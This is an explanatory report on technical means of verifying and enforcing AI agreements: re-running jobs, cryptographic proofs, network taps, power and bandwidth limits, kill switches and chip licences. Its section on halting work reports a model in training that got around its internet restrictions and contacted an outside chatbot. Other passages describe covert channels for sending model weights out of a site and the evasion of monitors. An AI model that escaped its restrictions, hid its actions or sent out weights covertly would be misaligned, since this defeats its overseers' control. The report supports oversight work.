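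The verifier can check an answer without generating it again by feeding the whole answer through the model at once, as if it were a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as generation. *VeriLLM* (2025) puts the computation needed for such a check at about 1% of that for the original inference. The verifier and the operator must use the same procedure for choosing tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some software skips the random draw when only one token is possible, which can put the verifier's random numbers out of step with the operator's.

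A mismatch can also come from an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that prevented Anthropic's software from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that deterrence would weaken if an operator could dismiss every mismatch as a fault.

If the operator and the verifier disagree about a rerun, Arun and colleagues' method can settle the dispute without a third party repeating the whole job. Each side submits hashes of its checkpoints, and a referee finds the first pair that differ. Both sides rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and the process repeats until they reach a single training step. They then compare hashes for each operation within the step, and the referee recalculates only the first one in dispute. With $N$ checkpoints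 at each level, the share of the job that each side has to rerun is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

or about 5% for $N = 20$. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes, which would suit a small neutral body. The method requires results that match exactly, and it guarantees the right answer only if one side is honest. *TAO* (2025) also narrows a dispute to one operation, but it gives each type of operation its own error tolerance, so the two sides' results don't have to match exactly.

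### Proofs of training and inference

Researchers have looked for evidence that takes less computation than a full rerun. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and the verifier reruns the segments where the parameters changed most. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the model supposedly just trained on. Other researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on methods of this kind. Arun and colleagues conclude that both methods lack rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value work. Both can still supplement random reruns, but a treaty verifier shouldn't rely on them alone.

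A zero-knowledge proof gives a much stronger guarantee. It is a short mathematical proof that an operator carried out a computation correctly, and it doesn't reveal private data such as the model's parameters. The verifier can check it quickly and needs no trusted cluster, but producing it takes the operator a long time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a 2024 system, that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

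The time needed to generate a proof has fallen quickly, at least for some models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 a minute for Google's Gemma 3. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 2,000-token answer takes 23 minutes. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. For comparison, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU in a large inference cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 120,000 a minute. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also consider full proofs too expensive for operators and propose lighter ones.

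Zero-knowledge proofs of training are much further from practical use than proofs of inference. Arun and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 125 million parameters. They estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it proves. For now, zero-knowledge proofs could cover a small sample of a company's inference, but not a frontier training run.

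### Network taps

A rerun or a proof covers only the work in the operator's records. A network tap gives the verifier evidence about all the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a tap on every data connection between an AI data centre and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. The verifier can later pick a hash at random and require the operator to show that declared work produced the matching data.

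The operator and the verifier each need protection from the other. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The device overwrites unused fields and releases data on a fixed schedule to stop the operator from hiding messages in those fields or in the timing of the traffic. Some fields need random values that neither side can be allowed to choose, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

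These taps wouldn't stop an operator from running hidden work, but they would make it difficult to get the results out of the building. Leaks would remain, mainly because a verifier that tolerates rounding differences can't fully determine what each answer should have been. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the worst case is

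$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40\ \text{million bits per second}$$

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this gap. It wouldn't stop an operator from sending out a very short result, such as the answer to a single question that a hidden model had worked on.

Taps on the data centre's internal network could provide more direct evidence of hidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that these taps log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. According to the paper, it is possible to tap servers, racks or switches, but tapping the links of individual chips would probably be very difficult.

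Nobody has built the full device yet. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites traffic at that higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design assumes that the tapped cables are the only way data can leave, so guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden radio links and people carrying storage devices.

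### Looking for spare capacity

Another way to limit hidden work is to show that declared jobs took up all of the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier checks a sample of the entries, and the two sides add up the hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If confirmed jobs account for 228,000, the remaining 12,000 are enough to run 500 chips all day.

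This sum counts a chip with a declared job as fully occupied, although an ordinary training job uses only about 40% of the chip's peak rate. The job can be rerun on identical chips and the times compared. If it took ten hours on the operator's chips and takes seven in the rerun, the operator has to explain the other three hours. A rerun can also tighten the energy limit on undeclared work.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents a direct test for spare capacity that doesn't require trusting the chip's firmware or its own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle it couldn't have solved in advance, checks the answer and measures how long it took. Other work on the chip delays the answer because it competes for the same circuits.

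Different puzzles load different parts of the chip. Multiplying large matrices tests the tensor cores. On an H100, larger language models running at the same time delayed this puzzle more. Another puzzle makes the chip search at random for a number that meets a condition. The standard deviation of the search time equals its average, so the verifier needs about 100 puzzles to measure the average to within 10%. A third type is a long chain of calculations, each using the previous result. Its timing is much more predictable, but it mainly tests the chip's general-purpose circuits.

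All three take computing time away from honest work if the verifier uses them continuously. A memory challenge takes very little computing time. The verifier fills most of the chip's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, it sends a new number and asks for a hash that depends on that number and scattered pieces of the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip takes longer to fetch it. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the difference was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure over a network.

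The memory challenge suits chips that the operator declares idle. It fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The remaining 20 could hold a model of at most 10 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, and training needs several times as much memory per parameter. But an operator serving a large model to customers can't give up 60 gigabytes on every chip. A different GPU of the same type could also answer the challenge, which Monfared and colleagues accept in their design, though a verifier could address this by challenging all the chips at a site at once. Monfared and colleagues haven't set thresholds for any of the puzzles or measured how often they would miss hidden work or raise a false alarm.

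### Covering both claims

None of these methods alone provides good evidence for both claims. The signature check comes closest, but it detects only the general pattern of the declared work.

| Method | Did the declared work run? | Did anything else run? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Shows that the signal looked right | Yes, on monitored chips | Needs a complete, honest reference |
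| Re-execution | Yes, for the sampled segments | No | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Far too expensive for large models |
| Taps at the site's boundary | Ties the records to real traffic | No, but makes results hard to remove | Nobody has built the full device |
| Compute accounting | Only with re-execution | Limits the unexplained chip-hours | Declared jobs may leave capacity unused |
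| Timing challenge | No | Reveals competing work | Slows honest work; unknown error rates |
| Memory challenge | No | Limits the size of a hidden model | Occupies most of the memory |

A verifier would therefore need to combine methods according to what each chip is supposed to be doing. Memory challenges could cover idle chips. For busy chips, the verifier could rerun a sample of the declared jobs, compare their running times, and use signature checks to look for undeclared work. Taps would make any work that escaped these checks less useful to the operator. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Rerunning 1% of all work would use up the 1% budget, leaving nothing for taps or guards.

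## Limiting power, speed and communication

An operator can slow AI work without stopping it. The operator can set clock limits and power caps, or change how many chips a job gets, when it runs, how many requests a chip handles at once, and how fast chips exchange data. Operators mostly use these settings to save electricity or to stay within the capacity of their wiring, so the published tests were designed to find ways to lose as little speed as possible. A regulator trying to slow a training run can use the same measurements to see how little a moderate limit would slow it.

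### Why a power cut costs less speed

A chip's switching power is proportional to $V^2 f$, the square of its voltage times its clock speed. *GreenLLM* (2025) treats voltage as roughly proportional to clock speed, which gives

$$P_{\text{switching}} \propto V^2 f \propto f^3$$

Suppose a chip draws 700 watts, of which 100 don't depend on the clock. Slowing the clock by 20% would reduce the total to

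$$100 + 600 \times 0.8^3 \approx 407\ \text{W}$$

which is 42% less power for at most 20% less speed. Real chips usually save less than this, partly because their memory keeps running at full speed. Ma and colleagues found that a fivefold cut in the clock speed of an H200 generating text reduced its power only about 1.5-fold.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured the speed of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model under different power caps. The table shows each speed as a share of the speed at 700 watts.

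| Power cap | Cap as a share of 700 W | H100 training | H200 training | H100 inference | H200 inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 W | 57% | 82% | 65% | 84% | 75% |
| 200 W | 29% | 32% | 26% | 36% | 24% |

At 400 watts, every combination lost a smaller percentage of its speed than of its power allowance. At 200 watts, the percentage loss of speed was only slightly smaller on the H100, and slightly larger on the H200. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*. The H200's faster memory can draw about 220 watts, compared with 125 for the H100's, so a tight cap leaves less power for arithmetic.

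The most extensive measurements of training come from Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*. They made 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s, with caps from 200 to 700 watts. For each job they divided the percentage cut in power by the percentage loss of speed, and averaged the result over the $N$ caps below the maximum:

$$\text{PFI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1 - P_i/P_{\max}}{1 - T_i/T_{\max}}$$

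Here $P_i$ and $T_i$ are the power and the tokens per second under cap $i$. An index (PFI) above 1 means the job lost proportionally less speed than power. All the jobs scored between 1.10 and 2.67. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 2.10 for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models depend more on memory, and the caps slowed the arithmetic units but not the memory clock.

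At an index of 1.27, a 30% power cut reduces a job's speed by roughly 24%. A 90-day training run would then take about 118 days, a delay that would hardly prevent the training. Colangelo and colleagues work for Emerald AI, which sells software for adjusting data centres' power use, and their runs lasted only 30 minutes each. Still, the independent H100 and H200 results support the same conclusion for moderate caps.

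An operator running many jobs can reduce the losses from a power cut by choosing which jobs to slow. In Colangelo and colleagues' simulation of 100 jobs under a 30% power cut, allocating the cut by each job's estimated index closed 63% of the gap between cutting every job by the same percentage and the best possible allocation. The estimates used ordinary chip telemetry.

### Different effects on training and inference

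A power cap has no effect on text generation for a single user until the cap falls below the power the chip draws, and then the effect can be abrupt. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a system with Blackwell GPUs generated about 48 tokens a second for one request under any cap from 400 to 600 watts per GPU. At 300 watts, it was 3.1 times slower than at 400 watts and used 2.5 times as much energy per token.

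Limiting a chip's clock speed reduces its power use even when a power cap has no effect. Ma and colleagues used clock limits to save up to 32% of the energy used for generation while slowing it by less than 1%, as long as answers were short or the chip served few users. With large batches and long answers, there was much less room to lower the clock without slowing generation, and a 280-watt power cap cut the speed of some models by up to 44%.

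A clock limit would slow most training and busy services, but would barely affect a lightly used chatbot. The operator of a busy service could compensate by changing the batch size, though larger batches make users wait longer. In Ma and colleagues' tests, processing 32 requests at a time instead of one reduced energy per token more than twentyfold, a far larger effect than any clock setting had. Vercellino and colleagues found that a server with four H100s reached about 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second. Sending requests to fewer, busier servers therefore saves energy but slows answers.

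Chips sometimes draw more power than their caps allow. *AI Application Benchmarking* reports that AMD's MI300X exceeded its configured limit when the cap was set below 400 watts. In memory tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, an H200 capped at 200 watts drew about 250 watts. Anyone relying on a cap should therefore measure the chip's actual power draw with a meter.

### Power swings and how to smooth them

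The chips in a large training job pause together, so their power swings add up. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers with a total of 64 H100s, the power drawn by the chips and processors varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The size of the swings grew in proportion to the number of servers.

On a large site these swings can damage equipment outside the building. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA analysed power readings from a large training job and found that most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines and neighbouring power plants have natural frequencies in that range, and a load that varies at a natural frequency can build up a large oscillation. Turbine shafts mostly respond at higher frequencies, from about 7 cycles per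 second. In January 2019, power swings of about 200 megawatts from a faulty generating unit in Florida drove oscillations that ended only when operators took the unit offline. Choukse and colleagues expect that large training jobs could produce bigger swings.

Grid companies may therefore limit how quickly a site's load rises or falls, how far it may vary over short periods, and how much of the variation falls at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to comply:

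| Remedy | How it works | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (Firefly) | Runs extra matrix multiplications when the chips' activity drops | Tested on GPUs | Under 5% of speed, plus wasted energy and processor time |
| GPU power smoothing | Limits how fast power changes and keeps it above a floor | Tested on a GB200 with an artificial load; simulated on real training data | 10.5% more energy with a floor at 90% of rated power |
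| Batteries or capacitors in each rack | Charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when they calculate | Simulated | Extra hardware and rack space |

GPU smoothing can't satisfy every grid company by itself. On the GB200, the power floor can be no higher than 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%. A 100-megawatt job could still vary by 20 megawatts, which is too much if the grid company allows only 10. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining GPU smoothing with rack-level energy storage, and adding a monitor that slows or disconnects equipment if power draw still swings at dangerous frequencies.

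At least one remedy, Meta's smoothing software, works on a real cluster. But Firefly's filler calculations make verification harder because they use energy and arithmetic units without advancing any job, so an operator would have to declare them as well.

### Cutting power at the grid's request

Grid planners must assume that large industrial sites will draw their full capacity even when demand is highest, such as on winter evenings, according to EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026). A data centre that can promise to use less power at those times may get a connection sooner. In September, Harder's *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (2026) reported that Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI had formed a coalition to promote such flexibility.

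Field tests so far are encouraging but small. In Phoenix, Arizona, Emerald AI's software cut a cluster's power by 25% for three hours. According to NVIDIA, all the jobs stayed within their agreed service terms. A five-day test near London in December 2025 used 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and more than 200 simulated grid events. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports cuts of up to 40%, and in one case about 30% within 30 seconds.

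NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes how software managed jobs in London in a simulated surge in electricity demand from people making tea during a football match. The software slowed more flexible jobs so that high-priority ones could run at full speed. A site devoted to one training run has no lower-priority jobs to slow. At an index of 1.27, a 40% power cut would slow that run by about 31%.

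The London cluster was also tiny. Its 96 GPUs would need about 200 kilowatts at the 2.17 kilowatts per GPU estimated for Colossus 2. National Grid ran the trial with Emerald AI and others, and describes it as a blueprint for Aurora, a planned site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia. Results from Aurora would be much better evidence, especially if the requests came from a real grid operator.

An order to cut a data centre's power use has to refer to its actual consumption to be meaningful, because the centre may never draw its full rated capacity. Vercellino and colleagues used their measured power profiles to simulate a 10-megawatt data centre for a year. Its computing equipment never drew more than about 7.3 megawatts, even with every server occupied, so an order to stay below 75% of rated capacity would not have slowed any jobs.

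### Laws on curtailment

Texas made some cuts in power use compulsory when it enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law's main provisions cover sites that need 75 megawatts or more. Large sites that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency power cuts. During an emergency, ERCOT can also require large sites with backup generators to run them or reduce their load. The law also provides for a voluntary scheme that pays large customers to use less power.

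These powers are meant to protect the grid and would be a poor way to control AI. A site can comply by switching to its own generators and keep its chips running at full speed. Colossus 2 had no utility power in 2026, so it had no grid supply to curtail. Even when an order does slow computing, it specifies only an amount of power, and the site's operator chooses which jobs to run.

Abrupt disconnection carries its own risk. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 2024 event in Virginia in which 1.5 gigawatts of data centre load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a power line fault. NVIDIA notes that generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and that a sudden drop leaves them producing electricity nobody is using. Grid operators therefore want gradual, predictable cuts. The rules for such cuts were still unsettled in June, when *Data centers are ready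 to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data centres were looking for common operating guidelines.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

Limits on power and clock speed slow everything that depends on arithmetic. A limit on communication could be more selective. In a 2024 RAND paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues propose dividing chips into fixed sets. Chips would exchange data at full speed within their set and slowly with all other chips. Each set could still run a trained model for customers, but a training run that needed many sets would spend most of its time waiting for data.

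Suppose each set has 64 chips and trains its own copy of a model with $N$ parameters. After every step, the sets have to combine their proposed changes to the parameters. In a common scheme, each set sends about twice the size of those changes. If each change takes $b$ bytes and the set can send $B$ bytes per second, the exchange takes

$$t \approx \frac{2Nb}{B}$$

For 400 billion parameters and 2 bytes per change, each set sends 1,600 gigabytes per step. With 800-gigabit links for every chip, as at Meta's site, the set can send 6,400 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes a quarter of a second. If the set were limited to 1 gigabyte per second in total, the exchange would take about 27 minutes.

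The same limit would hardly affect inference. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes 4 bytes, the set sends out about half a megabyte per second, or 0.05% of what the limit allows. But the set has to be large enough to hold the model. As models grow, regulators would have to permit larger sets, and each could do more training on its own.

Ansari cites RAND as observing that the H100 already counts the data passing over its links, and that chipmakers could add circuits to enforce a maximum set by a licence. Like the chip's other readings, those counts would need protection from the operator. The verifier would also have to check that nobody had connected the sets through other network equipment.

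NVIDIA's H800 chip is a partial precedent. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, NVIDIA sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with its chip-to-chip links slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which shows that developers can adapt their software to slower links, although this limit was far milder than the one in the example.

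A bigger problem is that training doesn't have to combine results after every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separate copies of a model for hundreds of steps before merging the changes. The groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the resulting model was about as good. In the example, merging every 500 steps would reduce the average delay from 27 minutes per step to

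$$\frac{1{,}600}{500} = 3.2\ \text{seconds}$$

If each step involves ten seconds of calculation, the run would take only about a third longer, and compressing the changes would shorten the delay further.

The *DiLoCo* experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters, but later work trained larger ones. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. The chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing, depending on how far apart the machines were. Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, in tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters.

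INTELLECT-1 took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so these results don't establish that a frontier model would train as well over slow links, but they make it risky to assume that it wouldn't. A tighter limit would restore some of the delay. At 10 megabytes per second, the same merging schedule would add 320 seconds to each step, and inference would still use only 5% of the allowance. But customers also send images, video and large files, which need far more capacity than text.

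Reinforcement learning is even harder to slow this way, because chips that only generate attempts need new parameters only occasionally. Sending all 800 gigabytes of parameters at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 13 minutes. Generation can take 15 to 20 minutes in each step, so a system that sends parameters while generating attempts could lose little time.

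## Stopping work and licensing chips

Limits on power or communication delay an AI project, but in an emergency someone may need to stop it. An operator can end a job within seconds of deciding to. Someone who doesn't control the operator's software has to use blunter methods, such as cutting the building's network connection or power. Researchers have also designed chips that would stop working when a licence runs out, even if nobody knew where the chips were. The table starts with the methods that depend most on the operator's cooperation.

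| Way to stop | Who has to act | Time to take effect | What survives | What restarting takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a job | Operator | Seconds after the order | Saved parameters and all other jobs | Repeating the work since the last checkpoint |
| Revoke access | Operator or cloud provider | Short for a hosted model | The model, and any copies that users downloaded | Reopening accounts |
| Cut the outside network | Operator or network company | Immediate | Jobs that need no outside data | Reconnecting the site |
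| Cut the power | Operator, or the grid company if the site has no other supply | Immediate, unless batteries or generators take over | Saved parameters | Restarting every machine and repeating lost work |
| Let a licence expire | Licence issuer | Up to the length of the licence | Saved parameters, which other chips could use | A new licence |

### Ending a job

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it halts jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains the policy. The company pauses training or holds back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out a halt in research. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI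 Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the job is safe to run) and gives it an ID.
2. The job sends this ID with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on the GPUs.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, then generates the output.
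4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends the ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
5. The engine's next check fails, and the engine rejects the request.

The job's own program keeps running but gets nothing more from the model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers' code changes often and varies between teams, while the engines share a few standard programs. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which the system needs to handle so many requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At 2,000 tokens a second, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a GPU in a large cluster, one GPU could produce 70,000 tokens in 35 seconds.

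If Control Room crashes or someone disables it, the engines reject every request until it is working again. A fault could halt all of OpenAI's research inference, but if the engines accepted requests while Control Room was down, an attacker could get around the check by crashing the service. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines running without the check, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

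Control Room covers research that generates model output. It can stop reinforcement learning, which can't continue unless the model makes new attempts at tasks. As OpenAI describes it, the system probably wouldn't stop ordinary pre-training, which doesn't request output from an inference engine. Control Room also doesn't cover the models that customers use. OpenAI says it can already withdraw those quickly, but doesn't say how long that would take.

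### The time taken to decide

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, and people may take much longer to give it. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026), the first reply reached the model at 9:50, the monitoring system raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, a person acknowledged it at 10:05, and staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

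OpenAI already had a rule for such cases, which it published in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they should have paused the September run by about 10:32, two hours before they did.

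The next table shows an estimate of how long the model would have had after the first outside reply if OpenAI had used Control Room, alongside what happened.

| When the order is given | Time from the first reply to the stop |
|---|---|
| Automatically, with the alert | 13 minutes |
| When a person acknowledges the alert | 16 minutes |
| At the end of the 30 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Actual stop by hand | 164 minutes |

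Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would barely change any of these figures. Automatic halts would save more time, but each false alarm would interrupt legitimate research. The monitoring also requires extra computation, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of the inference computation it covered.

### What survives, and what a restart costs

None of these methods deletes the model. A training job regularly saves its parameters in a checkpoint, so an abrupt stop loses only the work done since the last one. If a job on 20,000 chips saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the loss is at most 10,000 chip-hours and about half that on average.

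Deciding when it is safe to resume can cost far more. After a July 2026 security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time, resuming some under new controls and requiring more changes to others. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still on hold, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. As an illustration, leaving 20,000 chips idle for two weeks would lose 6.7 million chip-hours, though an operator can often give them other work.

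Revoking access works well for a hosted model, because its users never have the parameters. It doesn't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded or stolen, and running one copy may take only a few dozen chips.

Cutting a site's outside connection has a similar effect on customers, and also prevents an AI agent inside from reaching other companies' systems. But a training job can continue if its data is already in the building. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so cutting the connection would do little to stop that training. Disconnecting the chips from each other would stop a large job, but someone has to do this on site.

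Cutting a data centre's power is the clearest way to show that work there has stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes unplugging the site from both its main and backup supplies. An outside verifier could probably confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw and knowledge of its generators, or possibly from thermal images. Everything else in the building would stop too, so the paper recommends keeping important non-AI computing elsewhere. The operator could unplug only the AI servers, but the verifier might then need cameras or inspectors inside.

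### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill, which is dated 23 July. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cites unauthorised hacks by AI models as the reason for urgency. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

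A draft bill dated 13 July and published by U.S. Representative Lieu's office directs the Department of Homeland Security to write detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder responses, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or switching to an earlier version.

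The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a model hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and telemetry, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check compliance by audit, telemetry or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

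The draft covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s used 43.2 million chip-hours, so it would exceed that threshold if an H100 cost more than about $2.31 an hour to rent. For the draft to apply, the company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

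Those conditions probably exclude a new model that a company uses only internally, though the draft allows the department to change the definitions. Control Room, by contrast, covers research but not public services. The draft also excludes incidents during structured testing. It is unclear how that exclusion would apply to a model that escapes from a test and attacks a real company, although the draft's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment.

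The bill sets no requirements for the chips themselves. An honest company could comply by using software like OpenAI's, but it would be much harder to catch a company that secretly kept a second copy of the model running. The order to preserve the parameters also means a copy always remains.

### How an offline licence works

An offline licence puts the need for permission into the chip, so it could restrict a chip that someone has stolen or smuggled. O'Gara and colleagues compare licences to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of work. In general, the process would run as follows:

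1. The chip produces its identity and a new random number, and its owner passes both to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer checks the chip's registered owner and permitted use. If it approves, it signs a licence for that random number, with an allowance such as a number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the chipmaker built in, and adds the allowance to a counter.
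4. The counter falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

The random number stops the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip doesn't need a network connection, because the owner can carry the number out and the licence back on a storage device.

If the allowance is $A$ operations and the chip performs $F$ operations per second, the licence lasts

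$$t = \frac{A}{F}$$

A license for $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations would let an H100 train for about one day at 400 trillion FLOP/s. The same license would let a chip generate text for a single user for 83 days at 4.8 trillion FLOP/s. Counting operations therefore limits training much more tightly than light inference. To make every chip stop within a day, the issuer would also need to set an expiry time, and each chip would need a clock that its owner can't change.

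*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a central authority issue such allowances, so that a large training run would need repeated approval. It identifies forged licences as a key risk.

A firmware update may be the quickest way to introduce licences. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support them within a year if the chips can verify their firmware, reject older versions and store data securely. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. However, firmware gives an attacker with physical access a single target.

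### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control something essential, such as an addition or the routing of data. Each block would have its own random-number generator, signature checker and a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A few disabled blocks would make the chip's results wrong, so a thief would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

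The blocks would take up little of the chip. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and the other parts are small, so Petrie puts each block at less than 40,000. With 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is at most

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

Petrie expects the work of fitting the blocks into the chip's layout to be a bigger difficulty than the space they occupy.

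Each random number has 128 bits, to make repeats extremely unlikely. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each receive two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about $3.65 \times 10^{13}$ licences, and the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is

$$\frac{3.65 \times 10^{13}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-25}$$

Operators of a site with no outside connection might worry about sending out so many random numbers. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. At that size, 20,000 chips with two daily renewals would send out 6.4 gigabytes a day. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so someone who had tampered with the blocks could in principle smuggle out a one-terabyte model, disguised as random numbers, in about five months.

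The signing keys matter as much as the chip. A thief who obtained them could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would never work again once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. The design also allows a mixture of block types, in case somebody breaks one kind of cryptography.

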